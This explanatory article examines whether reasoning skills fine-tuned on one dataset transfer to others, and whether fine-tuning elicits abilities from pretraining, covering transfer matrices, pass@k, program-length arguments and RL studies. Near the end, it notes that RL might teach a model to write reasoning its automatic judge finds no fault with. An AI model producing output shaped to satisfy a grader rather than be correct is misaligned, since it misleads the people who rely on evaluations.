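# Do Reasoning Skills Fine-Tuned on One Dataset Transfer to Another? The Role of Pretraining in Language Models

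## What it means for a fine-tuned skill to transfer

Transfer, in machine learning, is the effect that training on one set of problems has on performance on another. A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting one token (a word or a fragment of a word) after another. Its developers train it first on a vast general corpus and then on much smaller collections chosen for a purpose, such as solving mathematics problems. The later training usually raises the model's score on problems like the ones it contained, but developers want the model to improve on other problems too. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, observed that most open work on reward-based training for reasoning stays within mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check the answers, although people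 ask models questions of every sort. Researchers disagree about whether the improvement extends to those other questions. They also disagree about whether the later training creates the skill or only elicits it, meaning that it makes reliable something the model had already picked up from the general corpus.

### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model starts with random internal settings and learns to predict the next token. The corpus contains the true next token at every position, so the model can be corrected at each one. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's account of six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports that the largest was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens drawn from web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and many languages. About 10 trillion tokens of the team's pretraining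 data were synthetic (generated by software), including worked mathematics solutions.

Mid-training continues the same next-token prediction on a smaller and more carefully selected body of text. The term is recent, and according to *OctoThinker* (2025), it reportedly comes from an OpenAI job description of mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that it still lacks a standard definition, and the amount of mid-training varies accordingly. The largest K2-Horizon model was mid-trained on 1.9 trillion tokens, about an eighth of its pretraining. Olmo 3, another fully open family, was mid-trained on 100 billion tokens after up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, or less than a fiftieth (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025).

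Fine-tuning is any training after pretraining that uses a narrower dataset, and many papers call it post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), one of its two main forms, the model learns to imitate written solutions, often produced by a stronger model. The model is corrected at each token, as in pretraining, but the text now consists of questions and worked answers. These answers normally include a chain of thought, the written intermediate steps that precede the final result.

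In reinforcement learning (RL) for reasoning, the model writes its own solution to each question instead of learning from a written one. It earns a reward if its final answer passes a check, and training then makes rewarded solutions more probable. Cheng and colleagues set the reward at 1 or 0 and checked answers differently depending on the subject. For mathematics and logic, a program compared the final answer with a reference. For code, it ran the submission, which had to pass every test case. Science answers can be worded in too many ways for a program to check, so a small language model judged whether the response agreed with the reference.

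*On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, distinguishes RL from SFT by where the training text comes from. RL is on-policy, meaning the model trains on text it has just produced. SFT on a fixed set of solutions is off-policy, because the text comes from elsewhere. SFT gives feedback on every token, but the model sees only the situations its teacher got into, and an early mistake of its own can lead to situations the examples don't cover. In RL the model trains on its own mistakes, but a single reward at the end does not locate the error. Thinking Machines compares RL to playing chess without a coach, and SFT to watching a grandmaster whose board positions a novice will rarely reach. The post focuses on a hybrid in which the model writes the solution and a stronger model grades each token.

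The order of the stages varies. Olmo 3's reasoning models went through SFT, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, then RL. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the team first ran RL on five copies that each specialised in one area, then merged the copies and finished with SFT.

A base model is the model as it stands before the fine-tuning under discussion, but it may already have been trained on reasoning examples. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and reasoning traces into Olmo 3's mid-training to prepare it for later stages, so the "base" model had already been trained on many worked solutions when fine-tuning began. Most developers of open-weight models keep their mid-training data secret, so outsiders can't check whether it includes similar material. The data may even contain the test questions or close copies of them, a problem researchers call contamination.

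### A dataset and the skill it stands for

Reasoning datasets are named after skills, which makes it easy to confuse the two. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, distinguishes the phenomenon a test is about, the task it sets and the metric that scores the result. In its example, GSM8K, a popular collection of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the stored answer. A model can reason correctly and still be marked wrong because it put the number in the wrong format or lacked an everyday fact the problem relied on. More important for transfer, fine-tuning that only fixes the formatting raises the score, and that gain looks the same as one from better reasoning.

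The choice of questions also limits what a score shows. AIME, an American mathematics competition that many papers use as a test, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Bean and colleagues point out that success on AIME would not predict performance on larger numbers. *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (Krishna, Naik and colleagues, 2025) uses two datasets that both count as mathematics but have rather little in common. GSM8K requires several steps with small numbers, while Goat consists of arithmetic on large numbers and has much shorter solutions.

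The same problem appeared earlier in computer vision. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained a simple classifier to tell which of twelve image collections a picture came from. Many of the collections aimed to sample the same visual world, so this should have been nearly impossible. The classifier was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Each collection had recognisable features of its own, and a model trained on one dataset can learn those features along with the skill.

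*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies an idea from psychological testing. It treats mathematical reasoning as a quantity that, unlike height, cannot be measured directly. Scores on several tests of it should then correlate with one another, and more strongly than they correlate with scores on tests of something else. By that standard, testing on a single second dataset can show whether training on dataset A helped on dataset B, but not whether "mathematical reasoning" transferred.

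### Transfer gain and score drop

Suppose a base model scores 50 out of 100 on dataset A and 40 on dataset B. Its developers fine-tune it on A's training questions and then test it on held-out questions from both datasets. It now scores 80 on A and 48 on B.

A reader who sees only the finished model will notice a fall from 80 to 48. That is the score drop, the difference between one model's score on a familiar dataset and its score on a new one, and here it is 32 points. A reader who tests B before and after the training will notice a rise from 40 to 48. That is the transfer gain, the change in the score on B that fine-tuning on A caused, and here it is 8 points. Both readers have their sums right, and simple arithmetic connects them:

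score drop after training = gap before training + gain on A − gain on B

32 = 10 + 30 − 8

Ten of the 32 points existed before training, perhaps because B's questions are harder. The other 22 arose because A improved faster than B, as expected from nearly any training aimed at A. So a score drop can be large even when there is real transfer. It can also be small when there is none. For example, if training had moved A only from 50 to 52 and left B at 40, the drop would be 12 points and the transfer gain zero. A score drop can have many causes, including missing knowledge, memorised questions and chance, so without the earlier scores it is weak evidence of what the training did.

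The share of the improvement that carried over is 8/30, or about 27%. This figure is convenient but rough, because it treats a point on A as worth the same as a point on B and is unstable when the gain on A is small. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) combines gains on whole groups of tests into a Transferability Index. Other papers report percentages of the score itself. Torralba and Efros used the "percent drop", which in the example would be 32/80, or 40%. Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues objected in *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) that this hides the starting level, since losing 75% of a perfect score differs from losing 75% of a score of 25. The rise on B can also be reported as 8 points or as 20% of the original 40. All of these measures summarize the same four scores, which are more useful to a reader than any single summary.

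Older papers also use "transfer" for a different experiment. Vu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks*, fine-tuned a model on a source dataset and then on the target, and compared the result with a model trained only on the target. Their gain measures whether training on A first helps a model that then trains on B. In the A/B example the model never trains on B, which is a harder test, so the two kinds of results are not comparable.

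The transfer gain has a close counterpart in image recognition called relative robustness. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) defines it as the accuracy on the shifted test after an intervention minus the accuracy before it. The paper also defines effective robustness, which compares a model's accuracy on the shifted test with what other models of the same accuracy on the original test usually achieve. A model can have positive relative robustness and negative effective robustness. If ordinary models that score 80 on A tend to score 60 on B, the model in the example scores 12 points below them on B, even though training on A raised its B score by 8.

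By definition, a transfer gain must be caused by the fine-tuning, so the prompt, the permitted answer length and the checker must stay the same before and after, and the training data must contain nothing from B. Large mixed collections can easily violate that last condition. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the fine-tuning data for SmolLM3, a small open model, included synthetic questions derived from GSM8K's training set, so GSM8K is not a new dataset for that model.

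### The transfer matrix

With more than two datasets, researchers put the scores in a transfer matrix. Each row is a model trained on one dataset, and each column is a test. To turn the A/B example into a matrix, suppose a copy of the same base model trains on B instead and scores 56 on A and 64 on B.

| Fine-tuned on | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 50 | 40 |
| A | 80 | 48 |
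| B | 56 | 64 |

The diagonal cells, 80 and 64, show how a model scores on a dataset's test after training on that dataset. The off-diagonal cells, 48 and 56, show how it scores on the other dataset's test. Transfer is the gain down a column, such as the rise from 40 to 48, and is separate from the drop along a row, from 80 to 48. The matrix need not be symmetrical. Training on A adds 8 points on B, while training on B adds 6 on A. Direct training on B, which the first two rows don't include, added 24 points on B's test, so training on A produced a third of that gain.

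Torralba and Efros published an early matrix of this type for six image datasets. It didn't need a base-model row because their classifiers had no knowledge of the objects before training. A language model already knows a great deal before fine-tuning, so a matrix without that row shows only drops in score. Krishna and colleagues include the row for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that they fine-tuned separately on nine datasets. Cheng and colleagues instead report each cell as a gain over the base model, after RL on 3,000 examples from each of six subjects: mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (predicting a program's output or input) and questions about tables. Their results call for some caution because they used the test scores to choose which version of each model to report. They tested each model every ten training steps and kept the version with the best average across 13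 tests.

### Several attempts per question: pass@k

A score such as 40% usually describes one attempt per question, and two very different models can get the same score. One might solve the same 40% of the questions every time and never solve the rest, while another might have a 40% chance on every question. With five attempts per question, the first still solves 40%, but the second solves about 92% (1 − 0.6⁵). This matters for elicitation because a skill that appears in one attempt out of twenty is present in some sense, though it is useless in practice.

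The measure for this is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. Running exactly k attempts and noting whether any succeeded gives a very noisy estimate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, therefore drew a larger number n of answers to each problem, counted the c correct ones, and computed

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

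before averaging over problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k answers out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to pick k that are all wrong. The fraction is thus the chance that a random handful of k contains no correct answer. They used 200 answers per problem and values of k up to 100.

With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 possible sets of five answers. Of these, C(8, 5) = 56 contain only wrong answers, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. Using the observed success rate of 2/10 instead gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67. Chen and colleagues show that this second method is biased and gives estimates that are too low on average. It amounts to putting each answer back before drawing the next, so one failed attempt can count several times.

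Pass@k depends on the sampling settings as well as on the model. It can also count lucky guesses as successes, since a model given a hundred tries may guess a small whole-number answer without any valid reasoning. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, therefore treats pass@k as one working measure of what a base model can reach and recommends inspecting a sample of the successful solutions. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, went further and counted an answer as correct only if every intermediate step was also right, which they could check because they had generated the problems and knew each step.

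### How far B is from A

How much evidence of transfer an off-diagonal cell provides depends on how different the two datasets are. The closest test to dataset A is a set of new questions of the same kind, such as more grade-school word problems in the style of GSM8K. If the new questions are equally hard, a model that has the skill should score about the same. A dataset that other people built for the same skill differs more, as when a model trained on GSM8K is tested on Goat or AIME. The subject is still mathematics, but the size of the numbers, the length of the solutions and the difficulty all change. A dataset on another subject, such as programming or science, differs even more, because the model may need facts that are not in A. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* similarly groups its tests into mathematical reasoning, other reasoning and tasks that involve little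 reasoning.

Any systematic difference between the training and test questions is a distribution shift, and shifts can differ in kind as well as size. Zhang and colleagues built their word problems from diagrams of arithmetic operations, so they could independently increase the number of operations beyond what the model had seen in training or change the story, such as from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. Human-written datasets rarely separate the two so cleanly. A model fine-tuned on GSM8K and tested on AIME faces both longer chains of reasoning and unfamiliar topics, so a poor AIME score alone does not show which of them the model failed to handle.

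## The argument that fine-tuning draws out abilities from pretraining

A small amount of fine-tuning can greatly improve a model's score on a reasoning test, and many researchers conclude that the model must already have had the ability. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a Stanford doctoral thesis, puts the inference plainly: if 1,000 examples are enough to bring out strong reasoning, then the reasoning was already latent in the pretrained weights. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

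1. A very small input (a few examples, a few changed parameters or just a prompt) can raise a model's score by a large amount.
2. An input that small cannot contain the skill that the higher score requires.
3. So the model already had the skill, and the input only brought it out.

There is good evidence that small inputs can produce large gains, but it is harder to show that a small input cannot contain a new skill. Most of the disagreement is about the second claim.

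### Large gains from small inputs

The best-known early evidence comes from chat rather than reasoning. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens in all. They took 750 of the examples from community websites such as Stack Exchange and wrote most of the rest themselves. On 300 new prompts, crowd workers rated the model's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and tended to prefer its answers to those of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

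These comparisons date from April 2023 and are now of historical interest, but the paper gave the argument its usual name, the "superficial alignment hypothesis". The hypothesis is that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. The experiment measured which answers people liked, so it provides little evidence about multi-step problem solving.

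In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to reasoning. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had one of Google's Gemini models write a chain of thought and an answer for each. They selected 1,000 questions from 50 subject areas, mostly ones that two Qwen2.5 models had both answered incorrectly. Supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. The score on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, or from 8 solved problems to 15. The score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose from 84.0% to 92.6%.

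Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3% on AIME, a difference well within chance, while 1,000 examples picked at random gave 36.7%. An automatic grader marked only 53.6% of the answers in the selected set correct. Yang infers that the model learned patterns of reasoning from them rather than correct answers. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already exposed the model to large amounts of reasoning and that their fine-tuning "just activates" the ability. However, their starting model had already been through instruction tuning, so the result is evidence that the model had the skill before training on the 1,000 examples, but not that the skill came from pretraining.

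Small changes to the weights can also have large effects. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters take up 200 bytes. Lin and colleagues showed in 2024 that a carefully designed prompt can get a pretrained model to follow instructions without changing any weights.

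Some evidence for the conclusion doesn't depend on small inputs. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) looked for reflective reasoning in models partway through pretraining, because many people had credited it to later reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model already showed it in mathematics, code, verbal and logical tasks after 198 billion tokens, and the behaviour strengthened with more pretraining. This shows that one component of reasoning appeared early, but it doesn't show that the model could already use it to solve hard problems.

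### The hypothesis in terms of program length

The 2023 wording leaves "knowledge", "capabilities" and "formats" undefined, so supporters and critics have tested different claims under the same name. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* offers a precise version. It starts with a task, such as grade-school word problems, a rule for scoring answers and a target score δ. The complexity of the task at that target is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reaches it:

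C(T, δ) = length of the shortest program whose average score on T is at least δ

The program has to be self-contained. To get 90% of word problems right, it would need to handle English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long.

Conditioning on a pretrained model means giving the program access to the model's weights θ. The program can run the model or train it further, and only the extra code and data count towards its length. This gives a second quantity, C(T, δ | θ), which is never meaningfully larger than the first. The difference between the two is the amount of information the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks are complex on their own but become simple once a program has access to a pretrained model. The definition sets no cut-off for "simple" or for a good enough score, so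 the results show a trade-off between program length and performance.

No procedure can compute the length of the shortest program in general. The researchers instead searched for short programs that worked, and each one gives an upper limit. They built them in three ways:

- **Examples.** The program stores some training examples, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the test. The model itself compresses the examples, so text it already predicts well takes few bits.
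- **Parameters.** The program stores a small set of added weights, called an adapter.
- **Prompts.** The program stores a compressed prompt and leaves the weights alone.

The length is the combined size of the Python script and the stored file, excluding standard software libraries. The tests were GSM8K, English-to-French translation (scored by BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation) and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows simple rules such as writing only in lowercase. Without help, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K.

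| Result | Starting model | Program length |
|---|---|---|
| 72.2% on GSM8K | Olmo 3 32B, pretrained | 4,358 bits (0.5 KB) |
| Translation score up from 22.6 to 34.4 | Olmo 3 7B, pretrained | 3,992 bits (0.5 KB) |
| Best score found on IFEval | All three models, pretrained | 1–2.5 × 10⁷ bits (about 1–3 MB) |
| Best score found on GSM8K | Olmo 3 7B, pretrained | 5 × 10⁶ bits (0.6 MB) |
| Best score found on GSM8K | SmolLM3 3B, pretrained | 5 × 10¹⁰ bits (6.2 GB) |
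| Near-best score on GSM8K or IFEval | Olmo 3 7B or SmolLM3 3B, after fine-tuning | about 10⁴ bits (1.25 KB) |

The half-kilobyte results strongly support the premise that small inputs are enough. The scripts alone take roughly 2,800 to 3,700 bits for the prompt and example methods, so most of each program is ordinary code. The remaining data, less than 200 bytes, is far too little to explain English and arithmetic. Pretraining clearly matters too, because no program the researchers tried got a randomly initialised Olmo 3 7B above 1.1% on GSM8K, whereas the pretrained model reached 67.6%.

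The 6.2 GB figure is probably a very loose upper limit. The program is about the size of SmolLM3 itself (3 billion parameters at 16 bits each), so it essentially contains a complete new copy of the weights. Those weights came from training on a dataset of about 3 × 10⁷ bits, or less than 4 MB, so a program that stored the data and repeated the training should be far shorter.

The fall to about a kilobyte after fine-tuning shows that fine-tuning made high scores much easier to reach, but the fine-tuning itself used a lot of data, 37.5 billion tokens for SmolLM3. By then, both model families had also trained on GSM8K and IFEval material.

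### What the argument predicts about transfer

If fine-tuning on dataset A only switches on a general skill that dataset B also needs, scores on B should rise early in training, without any examples from B. They should also rise about as much as they would from training on B itself. In the invented A/B example, training on A raised the score on B only a third as much as training on B did, which suggests that the two datasets did not simply switch on the same skill.

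The results of the small-data experiments fit this prediction, but they are only weak evidence for it because the samples are small. The s1 training also raised the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level science questions, from 49.0% to 56.6%. That is 15 more correct answers, and the training set included some science questions. Zhou and colleagues examined 20 answers to prompts unlike anything in their training data and found 80% acceptable, compared with 88% in a general sample of 50.

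Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) report a result less favourable to this argument in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K examples. The first scored 14.7% on GSM8K's test set and the second scored 46.5%. Learning to converse evidently did not draw out what the model needed for word problems. So even if fine-tuning draws out abilities from pretraining, it may draw out only a narrow set, in which case we should expect transfer only to tests that depend on the same behaviour.

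The argument also implies that if the base model lacks a skill that B requires, training on A should not supply it, however similar A and B are. Yang goes further and writes that no amount of post-training can elicit a capability that the model never acquired in pretraining. Taken literally, this is true by definition, since eliciting means bringing out what is already there, but the substantive claim is that fine-tuning cannot create the skill. If that is right, the same fine-tuning data should produce transfer in a base model that learned the skill in pretraining and none in a base model that did not. Controlled pretraining experiments can test this directly.

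### Can a small input contain a new skill?

A small input can sometimes teach a model something new. Suppose we invent an operation, a ◦ b = 2a + b. A model that has never seen it will do badly on questions about it, but a one-line definition could bring its score close to 100%. The model already knew how to read and do arithmetic, but it didn't know the rule. So a large gain from a small input shows that the model already had most of what the task requires, but the input may still have supplied the rest. Many methods of reasoning can be stated just as briefly. For example, Euclid's procedure for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers fits in a couple of lines.

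Program length also doesn't account for running time. A program containing the rules of chess and a loop for learning by self-play can be quite short, and DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength this way without a pretrained model. The formal hypothesis excludes such cases because it covers only tasks that have no short program of their own. But nobody knows how to estimate C(T, δ) for a task like GSM8K, so how much information the pretrained model contributes remains unmeasured. It is reasonable to assume that the amount is large for problems written in English, but much less safe to assume this for a narrow formal puzzle.

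Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* why a single example can have a large effect when the model already has the skill. Suppose a model has 1,024 equally likely ways to respond to a type of question, and an example fits only one of them. Seeing that example removes 10 bits of uncertainty (2¹⁰ = 1,024) and settles how to answer every later question of that type. The example only has to identify the right behaviour, not describe how to carry it out.

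They also propose a way to measure the difference between eliciting and teaching. For each training example, they take the model's prediction error when it first sees the example and subtract the finished model's average error on new examples. The sum of these differences, called the excess description length, estimates how much generally useful information the model absorbed. Random labels give a total near zero because there is nothing general to learn. The amount absorbed per example falls steadily as the dataset grows when training elicits a skill, but it can rise at first when training teaches one, because early examples are of limited use until the model has seen enough of the skill's parts.

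Donoway and colleagues report both patterns in Llama, Qwen and TinyStories models. When they first taught a model multiplication, training could then elicit a later task that it would otherwise have had to teach. *Bits That Count*, which uses the same measure, reports that a few bits in one example can unlock a large fraction of a model's best performance when the model already has the skill. The measure so far covers only supervised fine-tuning, and its value depends on the training procedure. Still, these results count against the strong claim that fine-tuning never teaches a skill. They suggest that it can, but that teaching a skill takes much more information than eliciting one.

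### What further examples add

If fine-tuning only drew out skills the model already had, performance should level off quickly as training examples are added. Raghavendra and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on 100 examples and then on larger sets, up to 10,000 where the dataset was large enough. The tasks were mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that require combining two facts. Accuracy kept rising, roughly as a power of the number of examples, so each gain of the same size needed more data than the last. The mathematics models showed a similar trend on GSM1k, a newly written counterpart to GSM8K, so memorised test questions are unlikely to explain the gains.

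They then used GPT-4o to classify the mistakes made by the base model and by versions trained on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full set. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors continued to fall. In a preference test, GPT-4o preferred the answers of the LIMA-trained model on 84.4% of the GSM8K questions, even though that model solved less than a third as many as the one trained on GSM8K.

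The same paper shows that fine-tuning can add facts. The test used 100 news events from after the model's training data ended, with a question about each that required one further step, such as naming the father of the singer in the story. Fine-tuning on the events raised the base model's accuracy from 12% to 37%. It raised the accuracy of a version already trained on multi-step questions, which included none of the new facts, from 27% to 55%. This contradicts the claim that a model learns all its knowledge in pretraining, but not the original hypothesis that the knowledge is learned "almost entirely" then.

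The continued fall in reasoning errors counts against the claim that 100 or 1,000 examples can bring out all of a model's abilities from pretraining. It counts less against the program-length version, which includes the target score in its definition, so a higher target can require a longer program. The fall also doesn't establish whether the additional examples taught new reasoning. A model that solves a certain type of problem one time in five could learn to solve it four times in five, which would steadily reduce its reasoning errors without enabling it to solve any type of problem it couldn't solve before.

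Li and Liu (2026) separate two kinds of improvement in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*. Elicitation raises the probability of behaviours the model could already produce within a practical number of attempts, while creation extends the set of behaviours it can reach. Their analysis shows how much elicitation alone can improve a model. In reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the base model, the ideal model gives each answer its original probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty, and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

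Suppose a base model gives a correct answer 1% of the time, correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and β is 0.1. Training multiplies the correct answer's odds by e¹⁰, about 22,000, which raises its probability to more than 99%. If the probability starts at one in a trillion instead, the same training raises it to only about two in a hundred million, so the model will still almost never give the correct answer, even though it was always possible.

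Supervised fine-tuning does not have the same limit, because the solutions can come from outside the base model. Li and Liu point out that rich enough demonstrations can teach behaviour that the base model would rarely or never produce. The s1 solutions came from a Gemini model, so the small size of that dataset does not rule out that fine-tuning taught new behaviour. A better check is to sample the base model many times on the same problems and see whether correct solutions already appear.

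## Testing whether the base model could already solve the problems

If RL only makes existing abilities reliable, a base model with enough attempts should solve the same problems as its RL-trained version. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing the two models' pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, as k increased. If the RL-trained model stayed ahead at every k, RL would seem to have made new problems solvable. If the base model caught up, RL would seem only to have made correct solutions more frequent.

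Extra attempts matter most when success is rare. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 72% chance (1 − 0.99¹²⁸) of at least one success in 128 attempts, and is almost certain to succeed at least once in 1,024. If the success rate is only 0.1%, the chance is about 12% with 128 attempts and 64% with 1,024.

### The base model catches up

The mathematics tests used Llama 3.1 8B, the Qwen2.5 7B, 14B and 32B base models, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Yue and colleagues compared these with versions that other groups had trained with RL, without SFT first. They sampled up to 128 answers per problem on GSM8K, MATH500 and Minerva, a set with many physics problems. They sampled up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, an easier American competition. Both models in a pair received the same prompt, with no worked examples.

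The RL-trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. The curves were similar for programming problems and for mathematics problems with images, although the starting models in those tests had already been instruction-tuned or, in one case, distilled (SFT on a stronger model's solutions).

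An invented example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 1% of the time. RL raises the first rate to 80% but lowers the second to 0.01%. The average pass@1 rises from 10.5% to 40%, while the average pass@128 falls from about 86% to 51%, because 128 attempts are now rarely enough to solve the second problem.

Yue and colleagues saw this trade-off develop when they themselves trained Qwen2.5-7B with RL on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection. They tested the model on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500.

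| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in pass@256 came later. The base model also did not always overtake the RL-trained model at high k. On MATH500 at k = 256, the RL-trained model was still slightly ahead after 150 steps, as were the models trained with the five other RL algorithms in the comparison, by one to six problems out of 500.

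The lists of solved problems support the same conclusion as the curves. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the RL-trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a published sample of programming problems, the RL-trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those. Yue and colleagues conclude that RL-trained models remain bounded by their base models. *On the Limits of RLVR* supports this conclusion with a theoretical argument that RL mostly redistributes probability among answers the base model can already give.

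### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A large k also gives a model many chances to guess. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 tries with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or about 64%. It would "solve" about 19 of 30 problems on average. Language models don't guess uniformly, but the calculation shows that one correct answer in 1,024 is weak evidence that a model can solve a problem.

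Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, found an extreme case in a set of probability problems whose answers had only 30 different values. Their starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solved each one at least once in 8,192 attempts. They propose counting only the problems a model solves in at least a chosen share of attempts. Across five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training questions, the starting model solved 15% of problems in at least a fifth of attempts, and an RL-trained version solved 23%. This measures reliability, which nobody disputes that RL improves, so it can't settle whether the starting model already had the skill. It does show that the starting model's advantage at large k came from problems it almost never got right.

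Yue and colleagues checked whether lucky guesses could explain the base model's correct answers. They removed the AIME problems that the base model occasionally answered correctly without writing any reasoning, and the curves kept the same pattern on the remaining 18 of 30. They also read the solutions that reached the correct answer on the hardest remaining problems, those with success rates below 5%. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of six problems, leaving out one ambiguous case, and the RL-trained model had one for four of six. Programming problems provide a further check because a wrong program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck.

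Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, applied a stricter rule to far more solutions. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if both the chain of thought and the answer are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which another group had trained from it with RL on 17,000 mathematics problems. They had a smaller reasoning model from DeepSeek check each solution three times, and reported results for solutions that passed at least one, at least two or all three checks.

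Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the RL-trained model, as in the earlier study. Under the stricter measure, the RL-trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the base model could not have memorised those problems. In one AIME 2024 example, the base model assumed that a rhombus was a square, made a second error about where its diagonals met, and still got the correct answer, 480.

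The advantage did not extend to every test. On MATH500 and AMC 2023, the two models scored similarly at large k because the base model could solve most of the problems with valid reasoning. On Minerva, RL did not improve performance even under the stricter measure. Wen and colleagues suggest that the RL data, which contained only mathematics problems with whole-number answers, differed too much from Minerva's physics problems and free-form answers.

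They also tested RL on models that had already learned from a stronger model's solutions. In programming, two such RL-trained models beat their starting model even at large k. In mathematics, a third did not, even when the reasoning had to be correct. So the starting model and the subject both affect whether RL extends what a model can solve.

These results depend on an automatic judge, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that RL may have taught the model to write reasoning in which this judge finds no error. They checked many of the verdicts by hand and agreed with the rejections. Still, whether reasoning counts as correct depends partly on how strict the judge is. Yue and colleagues give an example of a base-model solution they consider correct, for an AIME problem about how many residents own four kinds of item. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then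 adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, and it reaches the right answer, 73. A lenient judge would accept the solution because its final equation is sound, but a strict one would reject it for the arithmetic. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) shows a clearer failure, in which a solution derives −827 from a wrong equation and then states the correct answer, which is also 73.

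### Why RL can favour valid reasoning

Wen and colleagues explain how rewarding only correct answers can improve the reasoning behind them. Their one assumption is that valid reasoning leads to the right answer more often than invalid reasoning does. Suppose a model reasons validly in 10% of its attempts, and that valid attempts end in the right answer 90% of the time and invalid ones 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.18. Valid attempts average 0.72 above that, and invalid ones 0.08 below it. The RL method compares each attempt with the average for the same problem, so it makes valid reasoning more probable.

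Training does not fully correct the model's flawed reasoning. In the researchers' reproduction of the training, the model eventually answered many training questions correctly almost every time, but on a typical question the judge accepted the reasoning in only about 70% of those correct answers. Once every answer to a question is right, all the attempts earn the same reward, so training can no longer favour those with valid reasoning.

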